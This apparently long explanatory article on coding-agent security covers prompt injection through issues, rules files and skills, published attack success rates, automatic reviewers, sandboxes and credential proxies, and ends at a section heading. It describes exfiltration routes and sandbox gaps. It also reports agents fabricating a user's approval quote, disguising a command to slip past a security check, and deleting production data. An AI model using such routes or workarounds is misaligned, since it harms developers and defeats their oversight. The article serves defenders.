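Text planted in an issue does no harm unless a model follows it. In GitHub's 2025 test, a model that treated the issue as text from an outsider would have summarized it without reading Copilot's token from the disk, regardless of what the fetch tool and Simple Browser allowed. Some people would therefore rely mainly on the model to do what the developer asked and refuse instructions that arrive in files, web pages and tool results.

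### What refusal would protect

A model that ignores planted text won't use the escape routes that vendors have had to close one by one, or any still undiscovered. The developer doesn't have to set anything up. The model's attention also doesn't fade over a long session, whereas Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts.

Refusal can also prevent harm from hostile code that the agent writes into a project. In *Your AI, My Shell*, the full account of the AIShellJack tests, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) planted text that told the agent to put a hostile command into a source file instead of typing it into the terminal. The agent wrote a file containing hostile content in 277 of 314 tests. A developer who later ran the program would have run that content too, probably without an approval prompt, because developers routinely run their own programs. A model that refused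 the planted instruction would not have written the file.

### A second model as reviewer

An automatic reviewer, such as the one in Claude Code's Auto mode, applies the same idea with a second model. It is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the developer's environment. When it blocks one, the agent usually looks for a safer way or asks the developer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to approval prompts. Anthropic made Auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026. OpenAI's Codex has a similar mode called Auto-review.

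The reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment with testers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it harder by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Apollo shared some of the attacks, Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, and the miss rate over all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Apollo designed the attacks to get past the reviewer, so 7% is not the miss rate in ordinary use.

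Blocking a legitimate action slows users down. At Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included at least one block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the reviewer is useful without slowing people down, but the figure doesn't separate correct blocks of harmful actions from mistaken blocks of harmless ones.

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions also favors the reviewer. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 2.4% of flagged sessions with automatic review and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Harm was graded from 0, for a reversible change inside the project, to 10, for something like leaking a company's entire source code, and the gap held at every level that Anthropic tested. But both figures are shares of flagged sessions, so neither measures the rate of harm in ordinary use. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in Auto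 mode, that alone would lower its percentage.

### How often models obeyed in 2025

How much anyone can rely on refusal depends on how often models obey planted text, and in 2025 they obeyed it often. For AIShellJack, Liu and colleagues adapted their 314 hostile texts from an open-source collection of security tests. The texts covered 70 techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods. They set the editor to run commands without approval and asked the agent to refactor a project according to the project's poisoned rules file.

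They compared editors and models on one TypeScript project:

| Editor | Model | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cursor | Chosen automatically by Cursor | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% |
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.1% |
| Copilot | Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.2% |
| Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

The paper gives both 76.8% and 73.9% for Cursor with Gemini, but only 73.9% adds up to about 100% with the other outcomes it lists. When Cursor chose the model, 68.2% of the attacks aimed at passwords, keys and other credentials succeeded across all five projects, as did 55.6% of those aimed at sending data out. An attack counted as a success if the agent ran the intended command, even if the command didn't finish. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, the agent had carried out the whole action in 89.6% of the successes.

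These rates are high partly because the planted text was in a rules file, which contains instructions the agent is supposed to follow. In these tests, the developer also asked the agent to follow the file. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that its gpt-5-codex model ignored 98% of planted instructions during coding tasks. Those instructions were meant to do less harm, such as making the agent abandon its task or end with a set phrase.

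Wording mattered a lot too. With one way of presenting the hostile commands, 15 of 20 attacks on Cursor succeeded. Of two weaker ways of presenting the same commands, one never succeeded and the other succeeded once. A low success rate can therefore mean either that the model is robust or that the attack was poorly written.

The table also suggests that a well-trained model does not protect every product equally. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed planted instructions far more often in Cursor than in Copilot, although both editors ran commands without asking the user. This may be because each product gives the model its own standing instructions.

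### The Trajectory Labs test of July 2026

Current models do much better. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to compare Claude Code and Codex in the versions available on July 17, 2026. The company wrote 72 scenarios with planted text, kept them from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. An attack succeeded if it led to an irreversible action that could hurt the user, such as sending out sensitive data or committing financial fraud. Anthropic published these results:

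| Product and mode | Model | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, Auto mode | Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% (0 of 720) |
| Claude Code, approval bypassed | Anthropic's latest models, on average | 0.09% |
| Codex, Auto-review | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% |
| Codex, Full Access | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% |

The second row shows that almost no attempts against Claude succeeded even without the automatic reviewer. If the average covers the same three models, with 720 attempts each, 0.09% corresponds to two successes in 2,160. A drop from two successes to none is weak evidence that the reviewer helps. The better evidence for reviewers in this test comes from OpenAI's product, which had 137 successes without Auto-review and 42 with it.

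Some details of the set-up may have favored one side. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't in the results. Those attacks might work better on other Claude models than on GPT-5.6, which would make Anthropic's result more impressive. Or Anthropic may have trained its newer models to fix the specific weaknesses of Opus 4.7, which would make the result less impressive. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on browser tasks, but the testers replaced both vendors' browser connections with their own, so the test left out any protection built into the originals. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

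### What zero out of 720 means

No successes in 720 attempts does not mean that the true rate is zero. Suppose each attempt independently succeeds with probability p. The chance that all 720 fail is

(1 − p)^720

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.4%. If the true rate were higher, the test would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time, so statisticians call 0.4% the 95% upper bound.

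However, the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each, and runs of the same scenario tend to end the same way. If they always did, the test would contain only 72 independent trials. The chance of no success would then be (1 − p)^72, and the upper bound on p would be about 4%, ten times as high. The right bound is between the two, and finding it would require knowing how much the ten runs of each scenario varied.

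The same problem affects the comparison between products. GPT-5.6 Sol's 137 successes in Full Access must have come from at least 14 scenarios, because each ran only ten times, and that is hard to attribute to chance. The 42 successes in Auto-review could have come from as few as five scenarios, so the gap between 5.83% and zero is less certain than 720 attempts would suggest. Neither upper bound applies to kinds of attack that the 72 scenarios didn't include.

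Even a very low rate can be enough for an attacker who tries often. At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 63%

If an agent follows planted instructions 0.1% of the time, a developer whose agent rarely reads such text can ignore the risk, but an attacker who posts the text where a thousand agents will read it can expect about one of them to follow it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports the tests run on the model, gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes.

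This calculation also assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently. An average success rate of 0.1% could mean that every planted text works once in a thousand tries, or that one text in a thousand works every time. In the second case, an attacker who finds that text will succeed against nearly every victim.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, seems to have been somewhere in between. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would have been enough to reach 79%. The attacks must therefore have worked quickly in some scenarios and failed all 200 times in others.

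### When the attacker adapts

In a constrained coding environment, the same Claude Opus 4.6 had an attack success rate of 0% over 200 attempts. One objection is that attackers will look for a text that works, whereas Trajectory Labs used attacks it had prepared in advance on another model. Anthropic itself says that a fixed set of attacks "can provide a false sense of security."

The September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 contains both kinds of test, and the results are very different. For the fixed test, the security company Gray Swan picked 1,804 attacks that people had written in public competitions and that worked on several models. Against Fable 5.1, these attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time on the first attempt and 1.0% of the time within 15 attempts. In the coding scenarios alone, the rate within 15 attempts was 0.3%. The overall rate within 15 attempts was 9.2% for Google's Gemini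 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others.

For the adaptive test, Gray Swan used Shade, an automated attacker that improves by practicing. Shade practiced on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then made 200 attempts at each scenario against the newer ones. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic reports the share of attempts that succeeded, with the models' extended thinking switched on:

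| Model | First version of Shade | Stronger version | Stronger version, with screening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Screening is a separate safeguard that checks what a tool returns and flags text that looks like a planted instruction before the model acts on it. Even with screening, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in 35 or more of the 40 scenarios against every model in the table.

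The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93% on the same 40 scenarios when only the attacker changed. Anyone who relied on the lower figure would have overestimated how well the model resists a determined attacker.

When Anthropic's filter against hacking requests flags a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. About 64% of the requests in the stronger test went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through it, which implies that close to nine in ten of the attempts it handled succeeded. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, but the filter may have removed the most dangerous texts before Fable 5.1 saw them, and attacks did succeed directly against two other models, Opus 5 and Fable 5. Because users get both Fable 5.1 and its fallback, a safeguard against hacking requests made the product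 more vulnerable to planted instructions. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

Anthropic replies that the test deliberately favors the attacker. Shade practiced on the same scenarios it was scored on and had 200 tries at each, while a real attacker doesn't know the target's set-up and risks detection with every attempt. This is a fair point about a company's private system but a weaker one about coding agents, since anyone can install Claude Code, practice on their own machine for as long as they like, and post only the text that worked.

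Defenders can adapt too, and screening cut the success rate of attacks on Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters. Screening and the automatic reviewer together did better still when Claude models used a browser in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for office work. The attacks were fixed in advance, having come from testing against Opus 4.7, but 2.64% of attempts still succeeded against Fable 5.1 without safeguards. With both safeguards, none of the 1,100 attempts did. For Fable 5, the rate fell from 6.04% to 0.09%, a single success. Anthropic did not report results for the same combination against the stronger coding attacker, which would have been the more useful test for developers.

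OpenAI trains an automated attacker called GPT-Red. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, in results from August 3, 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user types the hostile text. It failed on 3.77% of the attacks hidden in emails, web pages, code repositories and other material that the agent reads. The other two GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, failed on 3.32% and 2.94% of the hidden attacks.

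The 3.77% from OpenAI and the 19.03% from Trajectory Labs both describe GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests used different attacks, tasks and definitions of success, so neither result refutes the other, but a buyer learns very little by comparing figures from different companies. Comparisons within one test are safer. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the new model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the document. Anthropic also found that Opus 5.5 refused the fewest malicious requests of the models it compared. Resisting planted instructions and refusing a malicious user are separate skills, so a model can improve at one while getting worse at the other.

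### Files that are meant to contain instructions

A developer's exposure also depends on how often an agent meets planted text, and there is much less evidence about that. The best figures are for skills, files of instructions that teach an agent to do a particular kind of task. Developers share skills and rules files online. The security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from the largest public registries and found critical security problems in 13.4% of them, including credential theft, backdoors and exfiltration, according to a May 2026 article by Liu and colleagues. Of the skills that Snyk confirmed as malicious, 91% combined planted instructions with ordinary malware.

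The 13.4% includes skills with other kinds of critical problems, and the 91% applies only to the confirmed malicious skills, whose number the article doesn't give, so neither figure is the share of all skills that contain planted instructions. The headline of Snyk's own report puts prompt injection at 36%, so the estimate depends heavily on what the scan counts. The figures show that attackers already publish malicious skills, but not what developers install, since a registry can hold many malicious skills that hardly anyone downloads. Publishing a skill takes a text file and a week-old GitHub account, and Liu and colleagues note that nobody reviews the skill first.

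Skills and rules files are hard for a model to handle because they are supposed to contain instructions. A model that refused every instruction in them would also refuse the project's coding standards. The model has to judge whether each instruction fits what the developer wants, and a careful attacker will write one that fits.

Issues raise the same difficulty, because when a developer tells an agent to fix an issue, its text defines the job, and an outsider may have written that text. *IssueTrojanBench* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a test of the same name by Singh, Yang and Chen of Concordia University, who generated 696 hostile versions of six issues from two real open-source projects.

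Hyrax (2026) reports that 66.5% of the malicious issues got past both the agent and the model. The rates were 79.2% for the Codex desktop app, 66.5% for Cursor and 41.1% for Claude Code. Most of the difference came from the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Cursor's rate fell to 41.1%, the same as Claude Code's, and with GPT-5.3 Codex it rose to 84.8%. Unlike the 2025 results for Cursor and Copilot, this supports the idea that a better model protects whichever product uses it. Both models are older than those in the Trajectory Labs test, so the rates themselves are probably out of date.

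In one type of attack, the issue named a fake software package as something the project needed, and the agent installed it 96.6% of the time. Even Sonnet 4.6, which blocked most other types of attack, installed it in most of its runs. Agents routinely install packages, and the request looks normal unless the agent checks where the package comes from. Newer models may well be more cautious. But a model that treats the request as normal has interpreted the text correctly and lacks information about the package's source, so better recognition of planted instructions won't be enough.

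Liu and colleagues argue that filters and refusals will remain fragile until agents are designed to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. Results since 2025 partly contradict this, because the best models now resist nearly all the attacks in fixed tests without that separation. But Shade's results suggest that their resistance is still fragile against an attacker who keeps refining the attacks.

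### Mistakes with no attacker

Refusing planted instructions doesn't prevent damage that happens without them. Nobody had planted instructions when the agent at PocketOS deleted the production database, or when the script in the options project deleted the live files.

Supporters can reply that the automatic reviewer covers these cases, because an action can be wrong no matter where the idea came from. At Anthropic, the reviewer stopped the mistaken upload and the mass deletion of training jobs. In a third case, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a role that would have given full control of the cloud account, and the reviewer caught the mismatch. Anthropic picked these examples, so they show that the reviewer can stop such mistakes but not how often it does.

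A good model can also work around a safeguard to finish the job. Anthropic found cases of this when it monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1. In one, the agent needed the user's explicit approval for a deletion that would free computing power, so it made up a quotation from the user to pass the check. In another, a faulty security check was blocking all of the agent's version-control commands, so the agent rewrote a routine command to keep the check from recognizing it. The automatic reviewer blocked that attempt. Anthropic found each kind of workaround in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

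## The view that the machine should limit what an agent can do

People sometimes approve dangerous commands, and models sometimes follow planted instructions. Nobody has eliminated either mistake. On this view, software outside the model should make harmful tool calls impossible, or at least make their effects reversible, so that these mistakes do little damage.

### Why lower error rates may not be enough

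Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, divides the risk from an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage the failure could do. Better models and better approval prompts make failures less likely, but the possible damage keeps growing because companies give capable agents more access. Anthropic writes that its own agents now routinely have enough access to take down an internal service, a level of access it would have rejected outright a year earlier.

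Even a low failure rate produces failures when agents do a lot of work. Some of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment got past both a person and a model, so combining the two doesn't catch everything.

A security exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 got past both the employee's judgment and the model's. A researcher persuaded an employee to start Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine instructions but included a step that sent cloud credentials to an outside server. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude completed the theft in 24. Because the employee had typed the request, training the model to distrust text from outsiders offered no protection. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network connections work in such a case. The exercise used a single prompt, so the result is weak evidence of how often other prompts of this kind would work.

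Maloyan and Namiot come to a similar conclusion from published tests of filters that look for planted instructions. Attacks got past six such filters less than 12% of the time in the original evaluations, but 78% to 93% of the time when researchers adapted the attacks to each filter. Maloyan and Namiot want limits built around the model instead: only the permissions each tool needs, network access only to listed sites, and a separate container for each project. They would still have a person confirm irreversible actions.

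They also recommend Meta's "Rule of Two", under which an agent should have at most two of these three abilities: processing untrusted input, reaching sensitive data, and changing things or communicating with the outside. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but it also applies to a planted instruction to delete a folder, because it includes changing things.

### The controls NVIDIA considers mandatory

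NVIDIA has a red team, a group that looks for weaknesses in AI systems by attacking them. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists the controls that the team considers mandatory for coding agents:

- Block network connections except to known sites.
- Block writes outside the project folder.
- Block writes to configuration files anywhere, including inside the project.

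The rule on configuration files is the strictest, because NVIDIA would not let the developer approve an exception from within the editor, so any change would have to be made by hand. Many of these files contain commands that other programs later run outside the sandbox. The planted files in Commey's tests got around a sandbox this way.

NVIDIA only recommends blocking reads outside the project and keeping secrets away from the agent. Ranking these measures below network controls makes sense if the network rule has no gaps, since a secret that can't leave the machine is of little use to a thief. But NVIDIA also warns that exposed secrets remain a risk even with network controls, and the leaks of 2025 and 2026 showed that a vendor can miss many of the ways data can get out.

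### How a sandbox works on macOS and Linux

Claude Code's sandbox is a good example because Anthropic documents it in detail. When the agent runs a shell command with the sandbox on, this happens:

1. Claude Code starts the command under limits that the operating system enforces. On a Mac it uses Seatbelt, which comes with the system. On Linux it uses a program called bubblewrap, which gives the command its own view of the disk.
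2. Whenever the command tries to open or change a file, the operating system applies the rules. By default, the command can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the developer has added.
3. The command has no direct route to the internet. Linux puts it in a network environment of its own, with no connection to the developer's network. Seatbelt blocks connections other than the one to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays traffic.
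4. The proxy compares the name of the requested server with a list of allowed sites, which starts out empty. In Manual mode, the developer gets a prompt for each new site.
5. Any program that the command starts inherits the same limits.

Inheritance blocks access that no inspection of the command's text can catch. If Ana blocks reads of /home/ana/private, a test that her agent writes can't open keys.txt there either. The network rules also stop traffic that doesn't use ordinary connections. Ping can't leave the sandbox, and the proxy checks a server's name before looking it up, so the 2025 leak through name lookups should fail.

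Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the 2025 article that introduced this sandbox, argues that a sandbox needs both file limits and network limits. If Ana limits files but leaves the network open, a command can still read the .env file in her project, which ordinary work requires, and send the contents anywhere. It can also download malware.

If a developer's sandbox limits network access but not file access, a command can't send anything out itself, but it can add a line to the file that her shell runs at startup. When she next opens a terminal, that line runs outside the sandbox, with her full permissions and no proxy restricting its network access.

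Turning on VS Code's sandbox does not block outgoing connections, according to VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*. The developer has to configure that separately. A developer who only turns on the sandbox is therefore missing the control at the top of NVIDIA's list.

### Where each control would have broken the token leak

In the 2025 VS Code leak, an issue contained instructions for Copilot to read a GitHub token from a configuration file and send it in a web address. A sandbox around shell commands would not have blocked either step, because the agent never ran a shell command. It read the token with the built-in file tool and sent it with either the fetch tool or Simple Browser. According to VS Code, the built-in tools remain outside its sandbox and have their own permission checks. Claude Code's file and web tools are also outside its sandbox.

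Blocking reads outside the project would have stopped the chain of events before the token entered the conversation. The block has to cover both the file tool and the shell, or the agent can print the file with a command, as Antigravity's agent did. In Claude Code, a read restriction in the sandbox settings applies only to shell commands, while a deny rule for the file-reading tool also applies to sandboxed commands, so Ana would do better to write the deny rule. Neither setting protects a secret in the project folder that the agent has to read for its work.

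With a restricted network, the model would still have had the token but couldn't have sent it to the researcher's server. The restriction has to cover every tool that can make a request. For example, Claude Code's list of allowed sites for sandboxed commands doesn't limit its fetch tool.

An agent can also leak data through a site it is allowed to reach. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers, so its proxy allowed them. Outside researchers showed that a planted file could make Claude upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers. Anthropic now treats allowing a site as permission to do everything the site makes possible, and Cowork's proxy lets through only requests that carry the session's own credential. A developer who allows all of github.com for a coding agent has the same problem, because an attacker can read whatever the agent posts there publicly.

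The token could not have been stolen if the agent had never had access to it. Claude Code's cloud version keeps the real Git credentials outside the sandbox. Git inside the sandbox uses a limited credential to log in to a proxy. The proxy checks each request, including which branch it would change, before adding the real token and forwarding the request to GitHub.

Claude Code can do something similar on a developer's own machine by showing commands a placeholder in place of a secret. The proxy swaps in the real value only on requests to sites the developer has chosen, so a leaked placeholder is useless. The developer has to list each secret and turn on an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt the traffic. On a Mac, this works for environment variables but not for credential files, which Claude Code blocks. GitHub's *configuring local sandbox settings* describes a simpler setting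 for Copilot that controls whether the developer's Git and GitHub command-line credentials are available inside the sandbox.

An agent can still misuse a credential it cannot see. Planted text could cause the agent to push malicious code through the proxy, which would add the real token as usual. Only narrower rights protect against this kind of misuse, because hiding a token just protects it from theft.

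A container gives programs their own file system, where the only host folders they can see are those someone has connected. If the entire agent runs in one, the same boundary covers its shell, file tools and helper programs. The University of Cambridge's *docker sandboxes for agentic ai* describes a set-up where only the current project is visible by default and a developer can add other folders as read-only. Copilot's configuration file is in the user's home folder, so the file tool would not have found it in such a container. The container would still hold any .env file in the project and whatever credential the agent needs to log in, unless a proxy outside the container supplies the credential.

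Ordinary containers share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel could let hostile code escape the container. NVIDIA recommends a virtual machine, which has its own kernel.

VS Code opens untrusted projects in restricted mode, which disables agents and prevents the project's own tasks from running. This would not have stopped the leak, because the planted text was in an issue and the user could have had good reason to trust the project on disk. Restricted mode is more useful against hostile repositories, as long as nothing runs before the developer answers the trust prompt. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in which Claude Code processed material from a project too early. Claude Code now waits for the answer before it reads the project's settings.

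As Weizman objected, developers can't get an agent's help with an unfamiliar project in restricted mode. A container with no secrets and very little network access is a better answer, because it lets the agent work while leaving little for a hostile project to steal.

### What would limit a destructive command

Ana's agent proposed a clean-up command whose last target was her home folder. With Claude Code's sandbox on, the operating system would block the deletion of most of that folder. Claude Code would normally still show her an approval prompt, because the target is a critical location. But the shop project is inside the home folder and is writable, so if Ana approved, the command could delete nearly all of the project.

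Claude Cowork can connect a folder in a mode that lets the agent read and write files but not delete them. This would protect packages/ from deletion, but an agent that can write to a file can presumably also erase its contents.

Ana could restore whatever she had committed to Git, if the history survived. Git keeps that history in a folder inside the project, and Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to only parts of that folder. The developer who lost the options project found that Git's stored contents had been deleted along with the files. A copy on another server solves this, as long as the agent's credentials don't let it delete or rewrite that copy too. Git usually doesn't contain Ana's uncommitted work, her .env file or the contents of her databases.

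A local sandbox does little to protect a production database, because the command that destroys it may be a legitimate request to an allowed service. What the agent can do to the database depends on its credentials. A token that could only manage domain names would have prevented the PocketOS deletion. If the agent that rebuilt the website's comparison pages had held only a test database's address and password, Prisma would have emptied that database instead.

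Separate production access means the agent's session has no production credentials anywhere it can read, including in other projects' files. Anthropic says a company can use an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can write to production. Terraform is more difficult because its purpose is to create and delete infrastructure. A team could let the agent prepare a plan, then have a separate system carry it out after a review, using credentials the agent can't reach.

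When these limits fail, recovery depends on whether there are backups that the same credential can't delete, and on how recent they are. PocketOS and DataTalks.Club both recovered from such backups, kept by their hosting companies, though neither founder had planned for this.

Backups can restore deleted files, but they can't undo the theft of a token. After a leak, the developer can only revoke the token and look for what the thief did with it. Microsoft reminds developers that resetting an agent's saved approvals does not revoke an exposed credential, and that stopping a request does not undo commands that have already finished.

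### Whether the limits hold in ordinary work

A sandbox can save developers time as well as protect them. In Anthropic's internal use, it reduced approval prompts by 84%, because Claude Code can run most commands inside it without approval. Developers might read the remaining 16% more carefully, though Anthropic doesn't report whether they did. The figure measures the drop in prompts, not how many harmful actions the sandbox prevented, and it comes from the staff of the company that makes Claude Code.

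There are few direct measurements of how well such limits stop attacks. Maloyan and Namiot cite one for Progent, a research system that enforces rules on what each tool may do, which reduced the attack success rate from 41.2% to 2.2%. The best models achieve a similar reduction through training, so limits are not necessarily more effective than refusal. The advantage of limits is that a rule without gaps works however the attacker words the text.

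Many developers have no such limits in place. The sandboxes in Claude Code and Kilo, another coding agent, are off by default. GitHub (2026) released sandboxes for Copilot as a public preview on June 2, 2026. VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* still lists sandboxing as a preview on macOS and Linux and as experimental on Windows. When VS Code's sandbox is on, it restricts terminal commands even if the developer has turned off every approval prompt.

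The default read rules are weak. Claude Code's sandboxed commands can read almost the entire disk, including files that hold credentials. Kilo's sandbox doesn't restrict reads either, and Zed, a code editor with its own agent, limits only writes and network connections for terminal commands. *Beyond permission prompts* says that a compromised agent "can't steal your SSH keys", but by default a sandboxed command can read those keys, so preventing their theft depends on the network limit.

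The default is permissive because programs need libraries and settings from all over the disk. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* gives a short configuration that blocks the home folder but allows the project inside it. A developer who uses it may have to add an exception for each tool that keeps its settings in the home folder.

The sandbox needs no installation on a Mac. Linux users need two packages, and recent versions of Ubuntu may also need a change to a system security policy. On Windows, the sandbox works only inside WSL2, a Linux environment within Windows. If something the sandbox needs is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it, so a developer may have less protection than they think. A setting makes Claude Code refuse to start instead. Kilo refuses to run the affected tool, with no setting needed.

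Tasks that need the network are a bigger problem. To install packages or download test data, the user has to allow each site, and each new site can trigger another permission prompt. Some tools don't work through the proxy. Most database clients can't connect from inside the sandbox even to an allowed server, Docker is incompatible with the sandbox, and Terraform on a Mac may be unable to verify encrypted connections.

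Anthropic's instructions for these tools describe how to run them outside the sandbox, with the developer's full access. So the most likely exceptions to the sandbox include Terraform and database clients, the kinds of tools that destroyed production systems in 2026. Exempting a script in the project folder is even riskier, because the agent can edit the script and then run it without the sandbox's limits.

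When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may retry it outside the sandbox, which can bring back the judgments that the sandbox was meant to replace. In Manual mode the developer decides whether to allow the retry, and in Auto mode the automatic reviewer does. In the mode that bypasses permissions, the retry runs without a prompt, and commands inside the sandbox can reach any site that the developer hasn't specifically blocked. An allow-rule that matches the command also approves the retry.

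Developers can turn off the retries and make the list of sites final. The sandbox then no longer depends on anyone's judgment during the session, but some legitimate work will fail until someone changes the settings. NVIDIA proposes a compromise in which a person approves each exception separately and the program never saves the answer. That would keep the sandbox strict, but people who already read prompts poorly would get more of them.

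Default limits also leave gaps around files that run later. Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to its own settings, to VS Code's settings folder and to Git's automatic scripts. It also blocks the file and folders that would make Git treat the project folder itself as a repository, one of the tricks Commey described. Anthropic's list of blocked files and folders does not include the Python environments that Commey also warned about.

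Stronger isolation can make a product less reliable and harder to monitor. Anthropic first ran all of Claude Cowork inside a virtual machine, but any failure while the machine was starting made the product unusable. Anthropic therefore moved the agent's main program out of the virtual machine and left inside only the code that the agent runs. Corporate customers also found that they could not use their security software to monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic gives them activity logs, but administrators can examine these only afterwards.

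Fadilpašić (2026), in *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes*, reports that the sandboxes of leading coding agents had weaknesses. Anthropic found that well-tested components from other developers had held up, while a proxy it had written itself had failed. Buyers can seldom check for themselves how secure a sandbox is. Willison (2026), in *How we contain Claude across products*, a blog post about Anthropic's article, complains that makers of sandboxes rarely document them well enough for him to know how far to trust them, and praises Anthropic for documenting its own.

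### Separating untrusted text from the choice of tool calls

A sandbox limits what a misled model can do. Some researchers have designed agents in which the model that chooses the tool calls never reads untrusted text. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) credits Willison with the basic pattern, in which a privileged model plans the work and calls tools, while a separate, quarantined model reads the untrusted text and can only return values.

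Suppose Ana asks the agent to summarize an issue and save the summary in notes.txt. The privileged model receives only her request and writes a short program that fetches the issue, passes it to the quarantined model and saves the answer. Text planted in the issue can ruin the summary, but it can't add a step that reads Copilot's configuration file, because the program was complete before the issue was fetched.

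*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes another safeguard for such designs, a monitor that allows or denies each tool call and can remove tools once the agent has read untrusted content.

Even when the steps are fixed, the values in them can be unsafe. If Ana's plan includes a web request to an address found in the issue, an attacker can choose the address. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, also tracks where each value came from and blocks certain values from reaching sensitive tools. In the Copilot case, such a rule could have kept anything in the configuration file out of web addresses. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that systems of this kind often relax their guarantees to remain usable, and that reviewers should examine those exceptions most closely.

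Agents limited in this way complete fewer tasks. Maloyan and Namiot report that CaMeL solved 77% of tasks with provable security in AgentDojo, a test of agents that use tools. They don't report how many the same agent would solve without the defense, so the loss could be anything up to 23 percentage points. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss "comparatively modest" and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning.

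Coding is probably a harder case than the average task in such a test. An agent that fixes a bug has to read the issue, the code and the error messages before it can tell what to do. Outsiders may have written any of these, and a plan made before reading them will often be wrong.

*Twin Agent* (2026) gives up some of the separation to deal with this. One agent reads the tools' output and sends short hints to another, which takes the actions and sees no other untrusted text. A detector blocks hints that appear to contain planted instructions. The paper calls the design secure, but assumes that attackers will struggle to write a short instruction that gets past the detector and also misleads the second agent. This again relies on a model's judgment, though the attacker has much less text to work with.

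## Agents in build pipelines, where nobody is asked

Some projects also run coding agents on a server as part of a build pipeline, a series of automatic jobs that test new code, package it and often deploy it. Nobody is there to answer an approval prompt. On a public project, strangers can write the text that the agent reads, and the server often holds the tokens used to publish the software.

GitHub's pipeline service, GitHub Actions, runs jobs defined in files called workflows, which are kept in a project's repository. Each workflow specifies an event that triggers its jobs, such as a new issue. When the event occurs, GitHub starts a runner, usually a temporary virtual machine, to do the jobs. According to Microsoft, a runner may receive the project's files, the text of the issue, a GitHub token, cloud credentials and keys for other companies' services.

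Suppose Ana sets up a workflow in which an agent labels new issues in her shop project. If a stranger posts an issue while Ana is asleep, GitHub starts a runner, the workflow copies the issue into the model's prompt, and the agent begins making tool calls. *GitInject* (2026), a study of such agents, points out that they inherit the workflow's permissions. They can use its GitHub token, run shell commands and post public comments, so one job can meet all three of Willison's conditions for a leak.

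The rights depend partly on the event that starts the run. Outsiders usually propose changes from a fork, which is their own copy of the project. Apache's *Important Security Information for GitHub Actions* and *Security*, Anthropic's guide to its own GitHub product, describe these differences:

| Event | Who can cause it | What the run can use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `push` (new code in the project) | People with write access | Secrets, and usually a token that can write |
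| `pull_request` from a fork | Outsiders | No secrets, and a read-only token |
| `pull_request_target` | Outsiders | The project's secrets |
| `workflow_run` (follows another workflow) | Whoever can start the earlier workflow | Secrets and write access, even if the earlier workflow had neither |

A new issue or comment can also start a run that has secrets.

### The flaw in the Claude Code GitHub Action

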